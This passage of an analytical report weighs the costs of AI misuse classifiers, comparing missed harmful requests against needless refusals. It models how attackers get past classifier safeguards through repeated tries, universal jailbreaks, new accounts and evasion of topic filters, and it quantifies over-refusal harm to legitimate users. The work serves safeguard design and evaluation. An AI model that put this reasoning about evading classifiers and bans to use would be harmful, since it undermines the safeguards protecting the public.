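Sharma and colleagues use a simpler model, in which an attacker must complete a series of independent steps. Each step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on the most successful participant in the human test, they assume that an attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and one with half the detail otherwise. The attacker then has a 77% chance of completing each step, compared with 95% for someone using an unguarded AI model.

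For a 50-step process, they report that the safeguards reduce the chance of success by a median factor of about 100,000. The average reduction under the same assumptions is about 36,000-fold. For a five-step process, the average reduction is less than threefold.

The model leaves out repeated attempts. If the attacker can ask three times at each step and recognise the best answer, the chance of a full answer rises from 60% to 93.6%, provided the attempts are independent. The average reduction over 50 steps then falls from 36,000-fold to less than fivefold. Novices may not recognise the best answer, so the real effect of asking again is probably smaller.

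Even a very low miss rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each try has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

If a classifier misses 1% of attempts and each try is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But we can't tell from the average miss rate whether tries are independent. If one attacker in 100 has a method that always works and the other 99 have methods that always fail, the average miss rate is still 1%, but a randomly chosen attacker has only a 1% chance of success in 100 tries. Attackers who learn from each refusal could do better than 63%. A developer can distinguish these cases by recording each attacker's results over time instead of pooling all their attempts.

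Banning accounts limits the number of tries. If the developer bans an account at its fifth flag, an attacker with a 1% chance per try has a 4.9% chance of getting anything through before the ban. The attacker would need 20 accounts to get back to the 63% chance. If identity checks make each account take two days to obtain, that is 40 days of work.

At this rate, an attacker would need about 5,000 tries and 990 accounts to get 50 harmful answers. A universal jailbreak removes most of that work, because the attacker can use one method for all 50 questions. This is a good reason to test for universal jailbreaks separately from single successes.

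Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of bans separately, because constant bans would leave the paid attackers little time to look for weaknesses. In the main test, attackers keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds time to their scores to account for the bans. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts have to adjust this estimate for illegal methods that the team can't use.

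False flags also do more harm when they can lead to a ban. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a harmless customer who makes 5,000 requests a year will get five false flags on average, and has a 56% chance of getting at least five. A lifetime limit of five flags would therefore ban many harmless long-term customers. A limit of five in one day would almost never affect someone who makes 50 ordinary requests a day. But a biologist whose harmless requests trigger the classifier 10% of the time would more likely than not reach that limit on any day with 50 requests.

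### Weighting the true positive rate by harm

The people who get past a classifier may be the most dangerous. Suppose the 100 harmful requests in the example come from 90 casual users and ten skilled attackers, one request each. The classifier catches 95% of the casual users' requests and 10% of the skilled attackers'. Its expected true positive rate across all 100 requests is 86.5%.

Now suppose that a skilled attacker's request would do 100 times as much harm as a casual user's. If we count a casual user's request as one unit of harm, the share of harm that the classifier prevents is

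$$\frac{90\times0.95\times1+10\times0.10\times100}{90\times1+10\times100}=\frac{185.5}{1{,}090}\approx17\%$$

The break-even formulas still hold if the true positive rate is weighted by harm in this way and the cost ratio is based on the average harmful request. A weighted rate of 20%, slightly better than in this example, gives a useful range of cost ratios from about 50 to 12,490, compared with 11 to 99,890 for the invented classifier. At a cost ratio of 20,000, flagging everything would be better, but a developer who relied on the 90% rate from a test set would use the classifier.

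The 100-fold difference in harm is an assumption, but the public demonstration shows how unevenly skill is spread. Of the 13,960 people who tried it, 339 got past at least one question and four got past all eight. An average success rate would mostly reflect the thousands who got past no questions, so it would help if developers reported results for the best few attackers separately. They would still have to judge whether people with that skill also want to do harm and have the means.

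Attacks that succeed can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on graduate-level science questions. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32%, and the other lowered it to 49%. If worse answers halve the harm done by the nine skilled requests that get through in the example, the share of harm prevented rises from 17% to 58%. But the large difference between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce the quality of answers less, and a score on science questions measures usefulness to a weapon-maker only indirectly.

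### How a classifier changes the number of attackers

Attackers also decide whether to try, so the classifier can affect prevalence as well as the true positive rate. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that most work on strategic classification concerns people who disguise themselves to get a better decision. Models of crime deal more directly with whether people choose to offend.

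In a model by Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, a person gains ρ from a crime or ω from staying honest, and loses κ if a court finds them guilty, rightly or wrongly. They commit the crime if

$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}\le\frac{\rho-\omega}{\kappa}$$

The left side is Peirce's score, which here measures how much committing a crime raises the chance of punishment. The score is zero for both always-flag and never-flag, so neither policy deters anyone. Always-flag is like a court that convicts everybody, where people gain nothing by staying innocent.

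If the court only wants to minimise crime, it should choose the threshold with the highest Peirce score, whatever the crime rate. When the crime rate is fixed, the best threshold depends on that rate and on how bad each of the two errors is. Jung and colleagues' rule therefore suits a developer only if deterrence matters much more than false flags. A developer following the rule would choose the lower of the two thresholds compared earlier, adding about 9,000 false flags per million requests for a tiny gain in deterrence.

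This model fits account bans and reports to the police better than refusals. A criminal in the model keeps the gain from the crime even if convicted, whereas an attacker whose request the classifier refuses gets nothing. Suppose a successful request is worth *g* to an attacker, trying costs *c*, and a flag costs a further *k*, for instance through a ban. An attempt is worth making if

$$(1-\text{TPR})\,g>\text{TPR}\,k+c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{TPR}<\frac{g-c}{g+k}$$

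If *g* is 100, *c* is 5 and *k* is 10, a true positive rate above 86.4% is enough to deter the attacker. If *g* rises to 1,000, the rate has to be above 98.5%. Deterring committed attackers, who value the answer more, therefore takes a higher rate than deterring casual ones. Refusing every request removes any reason to try.

*The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* reaches a similar result for network security. In its model, a detector benefits a firm only if the detection rate exceeds a critical value that depends on the hacker's benefits and costs. The benefit comes from deterring hackers, not from better detection itself. Below the critical value, the detector does more harm than good, but a firm that configures it optimally for its attackers is never worse off for having one.

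Counting harmful requests while a classifier is running can understate its benefit, because the classifier may deter some attackers. Suppose the model would receive 200 harmful requests per million without a classifier, but half the attackers give up because of it. The developer then sees 100 harmful requests, and the classifier catches 90. Compared with never flagging, the classifier has prevented 190 harmful answers, including the 100 it deterred. The lower limit of the useful range falls from 11 to about 5.3. The upper limit is still about 99,890, because flagging everything would prevent only ten more harmful answers.

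Attackers who give up on one model may succeed with another. If 80% of the blocked or deterred attackers succeed elsewhere, the classifier prevents only 38 harmful answers overall, and refusing everything would prevent two more instead of ten. Both limits then rise fivefold, to about 26 and 499,450. A developer who counts only harm done through its own model will ignore this, but people outside the company have reason to care about total harm.

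Conversely, a developer who flags nothing may attract attackers blocked by other companies' classifiers, so the prevalence measured before removing a classifier could underestimate the prevalence afterwards.

Attackers' knowledge changes over time too. *When Hackers Talk* models information security at a firm whose detector gets worse at telling attacks from normal use as its environment changes, so the firm has to keep maintaining it. Hackers can also share what they know, which raises the firm's costs. Sharing benefits the hackers only under conditions that force the firm to lower its detection rate.

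### Whether attackers can evade always-flag

Rewording a request cannot get it past a policy that refuses all requests. The error rates of that policy and of one that never flags anything stay the same whatever attackers do, though the number of attackers can still change. Fixed error rates give both policies an advantage over a classifier whose true positive rate might fall from 90% to 20% after a few months.

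The advantage disappears when the policy covers only one subject. To refuse every biology question, a developer needs another classifier to recognise biology questions, and an attacker may be able to get past it by hiding the subject as well as the intent. OpenAI's safeguards, as Cunningham and colleagues describe them, use a fast topic classifier to decide whether content relates to biology before a classifier that uses more compute checks it. Anthropic's near-total block on biology at the launch of Fable 5 also depended on recognising the subject.

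Suppose all million requests in the example concern biology, and a topic classifier recognises 97 of the 100 harmful ones and 99% of the harmless ones. Refusing everything it recognises leaves three misses and causes about 989,900 needless refusals. The invented classifier leaves ten misses and causes about 1,000. Blocking by topic therefore prevents seven more harmful answers but causes about 988,900 more needless refusals, so it is better only if a miss is more than about 141,000 times as bad as a needless refusal. The formula for an always-flag policy that misses nothing gives a threshold of 99,890.

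If attackers adapt to both classifiers, the comparison depends on which one they evade more easily. Suppose the narrow classifier's true positive rate falls to 20% and the topic classifier's falls to 70%. Blocking by topic is then better than using the narrow classifier above a cost ratio of about 19,800. The threshold would be 12,490 for an always-flag policy that caught every harmful request. If both rates fell to 20%, blocking by topic would add refusals without preventing more harm.

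Developers should also test topic classifiers against paid attackers. A subject is easier to recognise than bad intent, but we still can't assume a true positive rate of 100%. If the first stage of a two-stage system looks for the topic, a request it misses never reaches the second stage, so the whole system's true positive rate can't be higher than the first stage's.

If always-flag falls back to a weaker model for every biology question, attackers will try to get dangerous answers from that model. Even if the topic classifier never makes a mistake, the policy can prevent at most the extra harm that the stronger model would have enabled.

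Even a policy of refusing everything can fail if it is implemented incorrectly. In Anthropic's 2025 human test, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an output, which at first made one report look like a universal jailbreak. The same kind of error could let an answer through under always-flag. There was a simpler problem on the contractor platforms where Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run for almost a year, and no change of threshold could have fixed it.

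## Estimates of what errors cost

The hypothetical classifier does better than flagging everything or flagging nothing if a missed harmful request is between about 11 and 99,890 times as bad as a needless refusal. A developer only needs to know whether the true ratio falls in that range. Even this is hard to establish for the gravest harms, because the expected harm from a miss is a very large loss multiplied by small probabilities, and hardly any of these numbers come from data.

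### The cost of a miss

A miss does harm only if the person can and does act on the answer, and only to the extent that the answer improves their chance of success. The expected cost is therefore

$$\text{cost of a miss} = P(\text{acts}) \times \text{added chance of success} \times \text{harm if successful}$$

Suppose one requester in 10,000 would act, the answer raises that person's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and a success does $10 billion of damage. A miss then costs $1,000 on average. If a needless refusal costs $1, the cost ratio is 1,000 and the developer should use the classifier.

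Each of the three factors could easily be ten times too high or too low. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the cost of a miss could be anywhere from $1 to $1,000,000. As the cost rises across that range, the best choice changes from flagging nothing to flagging everything.

The extremes are unlikely if the three errors are independent. If each factor is equally likely, on a logarithmic scale, to fall anywhere between a tenth of its estimate and ten times its estimate, the ratio has about a 96% chance of being between 11 and 99,890. But the errors may well be related, because an analyst who underestimates how determined attackers are will probably underestimate both how many of them act and how much use they make of an answer.

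Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, break down a year's harm similarly. They multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the same product for a world without AI. To get the harm per miss, a developer would have to divide the result by the number of harmful requests the model would answer.

The number of attempts is the weakest input. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) bases its rate on the 30 mass murders it counts for 2017. If a service received 1,000,000 harmful requests a year and 30 mass murderers each sent one of them, they would account for about one harmful request in 33,000. If only one in a hundred of them would consider a biological weapon, the share would be about one in 3.3 million. Nobody has good data for choosing between these assumptions.

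### How much an answer helps

The largest public laboratory trial found little effect of language models on novices' success. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that simulate the production of a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

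So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. A later analysis pooled the results from all tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through most steps.

The cost formula uses the absolute increase in the chance of success. The pooled analysis of the core tasks gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Given the 6.6% success rate without models, that means about two more successes per 100 people, with a range from two fewer to nine more. Real attackers would probably start from a much lower rate, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, and its tasks stopped well short of an attack.

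The effect is much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also did better than experts on three of the four task sets that both groups attempted. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

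The two results are compatible if knowledge is only one of several obstacles. Anterola and colleagues treat a biological attack as a chain of stages that must all succeed, some of which depend more on physical skill and materials than on information. Suppose a model raises the chance of completing the planning stage from 20% to 80%, and the chance of completing all the other stages is one in 10,000. The chance of a successful attack quadruples, but only from 0.002% to 0.008%. Anterola and colleagues warn that multiplying stages can understate the danger, because an attacker who fails by one route can sometimes take another.

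Newer models may help attackers more. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) contrasts two studies of biological attacks. A 2024 study found that language models gave no statistically significant help with planning, while a RAND study published in December 2025 concluded that then-current models could guide users through the technical steps. The studies used different methods and measured different outcomes, so the contrast doesn't show how fast the risk has grown. Anthropic says its own assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they could not find anywhere else, but its post gives no figure for the added chance of success.

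The added chance also depends on what else the person could use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the developer's model gave people no more help with biological weapons than a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download. By this measure, a miss adds almost no risk, since the person could get the same help from the open-weight model.

One objection is that every developer can make this argument by pointing to the others. Each company's contribution then looks negligible, while the industry as a whole provides a great deal of help. The argument is sound when the alternative is a model people have already downloaded, because no one can take it back, but weaker when it is a competitor's online service, which could add a classifier too.

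Cybercrime has the best data on the size of the harm. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also cite the FBI's 2024 figures of $16.6 billion in losses from 859,532 complaints, which is about $19,300 per complaint. If one missed request in ten led to an attempted crime of that size, and the answer raised its chance of success by one percentage point, a miss would cost about $19. If a false flag costs $1, that is barely enough to justify running the invented classifier. For biology, Anterola and colleagues give no figures for the number of attempts or the harm per success because they consider the evidence too thin.

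### The cost of a false flag

When a classifier blocks a harmless request, the user loses the value of the answer or spends time getting it another way, and may stop using the service. If rewording a request takes three minutes and the user's time is worth $20 an hour, the false flag costs $1.

The average cost of a false flag can hide much larger losses to a few people. Suppose 1% of false flags each cost a professional $200 of work and the rest cost $1 each. The average is $2.99, and the professionals bear about two-thirds of the total. By that average, a $1,000 miss is only about 334 times as bad as a false flag.

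Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how often users give up after a refusal. Language models respond with some randomness, so a model may refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev used logs from 15 models to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. He had precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and traffic. In seven, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

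A simple comparison of refused and answered conversations can greatly exaggerate the loss, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner anyway. For the model Koala-13b, the simple comparison gave a drop of 21 points, but after Kireyev adjusted for prompt content, the drop was about 3 points and compatible with zero.

The effect of a refusal depends on the users as well as the model. A refusal by GPT-4o lowered the share of users who continued the conversation by 7.6 points in general traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample with more risky prompts. Users who continue also aren't necessarily satisfied. In the one case where refusals seemed to make people continue more, 78% of the non-empty follow-up messages repeated or escalated the refused request.

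Kireyev's figures cover only the rest of the conversation, so they don't show how many customers cancel. They also come from prompts that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky, some of which the model was right to refuse. If an abandoned conversation loses $2 of value, a 10-point drop in the share of conversations that continue adds 20 cents to the cost of a false flag, but cancelled subscriptions could add much more.

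Surveys and experiments measure annoyance more directly. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were less satisfied with refusals than with answers the model had made up. When refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Refusals did not significantly change how satisfied people were with the model's other answers, which gives some support to counting each false flag separately and adding them up, at least at the frequencies tested.

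*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that every style of refusal made people think worse of the model, but a partial answer lowered their opinion less than half as much as a direct refusal. Malicious users reacted more negatively to justified refusals than harmless users did to mistaken ones. A developer who uses the anger in complaints to estimate the harm from false flags may therefore be partly measuring the anger of people it was right to refuse.

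The lasting effects of a refusal may also differ from first reactions to it. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals about refusals in conversations about mental health. Respondents rated the long-term psychological effects more positively than the short-term ones (4.07 against 3.49). This is weak evidence that refusals help, because only 13 of the users had experienced one, but it is a reason not to treat immediate annoyance as the full measure of harm.

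Some false flags harm people other than the user. If a classifier refuses to help a security engineer find a flaw, the engineer's customers may remain exposed to attack. Anterola and colleagues leave such defensive benefits out of their estimate of cyber harm and acknowledge that this overstates the net harm.

### Asking people how many false flags they would accept

Doctors avoid valuing each error separately by asking how many needless procedures they would accept to find one case. The urologist in the earlier example would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, which implies a cost ratio of 9. Vickers and colleagues also report a urologist's reasons for not biopsying anyone with a risk below 5%: about 5% of all 70-year-olds have high-grade disease, and about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. This lower limit of 5% and the upper limit of 20% described earlier give plausible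 cost ratios from 4 to 19.

To address the objection that the answers are subjective, Vickers and colleagues suggest varying the ratio to see whether the decision changes. In their example, biopsying everyone is still better than using the new marker if the ratio is 19 instead of 9.

A developer could use the same approach by deciding whether they would refuse 11 more harmless requests to stop one more harmful one, and whether they would refuse 99,890 more. A developer who would accept the first tradeoff but not the second should prefer the invented classifier to flagging everything or flagging nothing, and doesn't need to name an exact ratio.

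The urologist's answers are probably more reliable than a biosecurity expert's would be. Urologists see cancers and infections regularly and know roughly how common each is. Nobody has similar experience with attacks that resulted from a chatbot's answer, and few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 10,000 and 100,000 refusals.

The question also has to specify what a flag achieves. Vickers and colleagues' 2019 guide gives the example of a drug with a 1% risk of a side effect as bad as a heart attack. If the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, it is worth taking when the risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevents 20%, it is worth taking above 5%. Similarly, if half the people refused get the same help elsewhere, experts who assume that a flag always stops the attack will give a ratio twice as high as it should be.

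Medicine has another advantage because the same patient faces both risks, so a man who hates needles can accept a higher chance of a missed cancer. With a misuse classifier, biologists and other users face the refusals, while the victims of a miss may never have used the model. A vaccine researcher and a biosecurity official could give very different ratios without either being wrong about the facts, and averaging their answers would not settle how much inconvenience one group should accept to protect the other.

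### Putting both errors in money

Stating the cost of both errors in dollars makes the trade-off explicit, but it requires a dollar value for human life. At an assumed $10 million a life, the $10 billion loss in the invented case corresponds to 1,000 deaths. Anterola and colleagues note that this conversion is possible, but they count biological harm in casualties to avoid adding a disputable number.

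A developer needs some conversion to compare deaths with refusals, but can show that conversion separately. In the invented case, each miss causes 0.0001 deaths on average. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the developer accepts up to 1,000 needless refusals to prevent one miss, or 10 million to prevent one death. People may find the number of refusals per death prevented easier to judge than the cost ratio or a dollar figure, and those who disagree can see whether they disagree about the probabilities or about the value of a life.

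### Inferring the ratio from a developer's choices

Vickers and colleagues argue that using a test to make decisions requires a threshold probability. A developer who declines to state a cost ratio still reveals something about it by choosing a threshold or scoring rule.

Kramár and colleagues' weighted error is an example. Suppose a metric gives the miss rate a weight $w_m$ and the false positive rate a weight $w_f$. It ranks classifiers by expected cost if the weights are in the same proportion as the terms of the cost formula, π*R* and 1 − π. This gives

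$$R = \frac{w_m}{w_f}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

If we apply the weights that Kramár and colleagues state to each of their nine test sets, they add up to 25 for misses and 104 for false flags. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, the implied cost ratio is 25/104 × 9,999, or about 2,400. Other readings of the same study give different answers:

| Reading | Miss weight | False-flag weight | Implied cost ratio |
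| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated weights applied to every test set | 25 | 104 | 2,400 |
| Error rates averaged within groups, which reproduces the published errors | 5 | 52 | 960 |
| The two data sets used to choose thresholds | 5 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Earlier metric, averaged within groups | 1 | 52 | 190 |

The assumed prevalence matters even more, and the study doesn't give one. The inferred ratio of 2,400 becomes 24 if one request in 100 is harmful and 240,000 if one in 1,000,000 is. The invented classifier would still beat flagging everything at the first prevalence and flagging nothing at the second, because its useful range moves by almost the same factor as the ratio. The ratio is therefore more useful for comparing classifiers under one assumed prevalence than for estimating how bad a miss is.

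The researchers also didn't derive the weights from estimates of harm. They changed the miss weight because miss rates were high, so the change reflects which error rates they found acceptable, given the classifiers they had. With better classifiers, they might have kept the original weight.

A weight on an error rate also combines how serious each error is with how often it could occur. Hard negatives have a weight of 2, against 50 for ordinary prompts. If security questions make up 1% of harmless traffic, these weights imply that a false flag on one is about four times as serious as a false flag on an ordinary prompt, although the lower weight seems to mean that it matters less.

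Some scoring rules don't imply a cost ratio. Kramár and colleagues' automated search for probe designs minimised the largest of several weighted error rates instead of their sum. Under that rule, reducing any weighted error rate other than the largest doesn't improve the score, however much harm it would prevent.

Companies' blocking policies give only rough bounds on the cost ratio. Anthropic's near-total block on biology at the launch of Fable 5 suggests that it considered misses serious enough to rule out the narrower classifier it could have used at the time. Anthropic also describes blocking a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless, which implies a ratio well above 1 but doesn't show how far above. A company may also weigh lawsuits, regulation and its reputation, so the ratio inferred from its choices may not be the right one for society.

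### Average costs and rare catastrophes

The cost of a miss affects expected cost only through its mean. Vickers and colleagues defend choosing the policy with the best expected result even if the difference isn't statistically significant. They argue that someone in a hurry should take the bus route with the shorter average time, even if the data can't rule out that the other route is faster. Confidence intervals are still useful for deciding whether to do more research.

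The mean cost of a miss can be very different from the typical cost. In the case with three independent errors, the central estimate was $1,000 but the mean is about $9,900, because each factor's true value can be at most 90% below its estimate but up to 900% above it.

Rare catastrophes can widen the gap. Suppose 99% of successful attacks do $1 billion of damage and 1% do $10 trillion. With the same chances of acting and succeeding as before, a miss costs $100 if we count only the typical attack, but about $10,100 on average. The rare attacks account for 99% of that average. If they made up 10% of successes, the average would be about $100,090, and flagging everything would be slightly better than using the invented classifier. No developer has seen enough of these attacks to know whether the rare ones make up 1% or 10% of successes.

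For some distributions of damage, the mean depends mostly on the worst case considered. Suppose every successful attack does at least $1 million of damage, and the chance of more than *h* million dollars of damage is $1/\sqrt{h}$. The median damage is then $4 million. If damage can't exceed $1 trillion, the mean is about $2 billion. Raising the limit to $100 trillion raises the mean to about $20 billion but doesn't change the median.

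In Anterola and colleagues' illustrative model, about 73% of the added cyber harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, so ordinary crime statistics are a reasonable guide to most of that harm. They caution that this share depends partly on their assumptions.

A developer can't leave remote, unverifiable catastrophes out of the estimate, because preventing them may be the main reason for having the classifier. But many people object to letting such a catastrophe decide a policy that affects millions of harmless users, and the developer should look equally hard for rare, large losses from false flags. Suppose one false flag in 10 million delays by a week a treatment that would save 1,000 lives a year. At $10 million a life, this adds about $19 to the average cost of a false flag. If false flags otherwise cost $1 and a miss costs $1,000, the cost ratio falls from 1,000 to about 50.

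Another approach is to cap the total harm. Under Anterola and colleagues' assumptions, keeping the added cyber harm below $1 billion a year would require reducing exposure to about 1.5% of its level under unrestricted public API access. A cap doesn't require putting a dollar value on refusals, but developers can't use it to identify a policy that refuses too much, because flagging everything satisfies any cap.

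### Minimax regret

A developer with no credible probabilities for the cost ratio could use minimax regret. The regret of a policy at a given ratio is its cost minus the cost of the best policy at that ratio. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. For the running example, the largest regrets, measured in false flags per million requests, are:

| Policy | Cost ratio from 1 to 100,000 | Cost ratio from 1 to 1,000,000 |
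| --- | --- | --- |
| Never-flag | 9,000,100 | 99,000,100 |
| Always-flag | 999,800 | 999,800 |
| Classifier | 1,100 | 9,001,100 |

The rule picks the classifier for the narrower range and always-flag for the wider one, switching when the top of the range passes about 199,870. The developer doesn't have to say how likely a ratio of 1,000,000 is, but whether they include it determines which option the rule picks. In practice, this brings back the judgement about probabilities that the rule was meant to avoid.

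The result also depends on whether we measure regret in false flags or in misses. In misses, the largest regret over the wider range is 99 for never-flag, 910 for the classifier and 999,800 for always-flag, so under the rule we would choose never-flag. For weapons, it makes more sense to hold the cost of a refusal fixed and measure in false flags, as it does with averages over a range of cost ratios.

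Dividing each policy's loss by the best policy's loss, instead of subtracting, makes the result independent of units. Over the wider range, the classifier's loss is at most about 10 times the best policy's, compared with up to 100 times for never-flag and up to 9,999 times for always-flag, so the classifier is the best choice by this measure. But a tenfold loss then counts as equally serious whether the best policy's loss is equivalent to 100 false flags or a million, which is hard to accept if the larger loss is a catastrophe.

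### Harms that do not add up

All these calculations assume that ten misses do ten times as much harm as one. The true figure may be lower if one leaked recipe is enough for an attack, because further leaks may add little. It may be higher if an attack needs many separate answers, since a few misses may then do no harm at all.

Suppose the 100 harmful requests in the example would do a fixed amount of harm if the model answered them all, and the classifier has an independent 10% chance of missing each one. The last column gives the total harm, measured in false flags, for which the classifier beats both flagging everything and flagging nothing.

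| How the harm arises | Share the classifier prevents | Total harm for which the classifier is best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally from each answer | 90% | 1,111 to 9,989,000 |
| Entirely from the first answer | 0.003% | None |
| Only if at least 20 requests get answers | 99.8% | 1,002 to about 500 million |

When one answer is enough for an attack, the classifier is almost certain to let at least one harmful request through, so it makes about 1,000 false flags for almost no benefit. The developer should flag everything if the total harm from an attack exceeds the harm from 999,900 false flags, and nothing if it doesn't. When an attack needs 20 answers, the classifier is nearly as safe as flagging everything and refuses far fewer harmless requests. The classifier's true positive rate is 90% in all three cases.

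Counting harmful projects instead of requests, as Clymer and colleagues' model allows, solves part of this problem if different people's projects do separate harm. The harm isn't separate if one person's success makes the next attack easier, or if two attacks would have hit the same victims.

Anterola and colleagues add up the harm from separate kinds of cybercrime, but note that one kind can lead to another, as when a ransomware attack starts with stolen passwords. They suggest replacing the sum with a tree of linked events, in which each final outcome counts once, weighted by its probability. A developer could then value a flag by how much it lowers the chance of each outcome, but would need to estimate a probability for every link.
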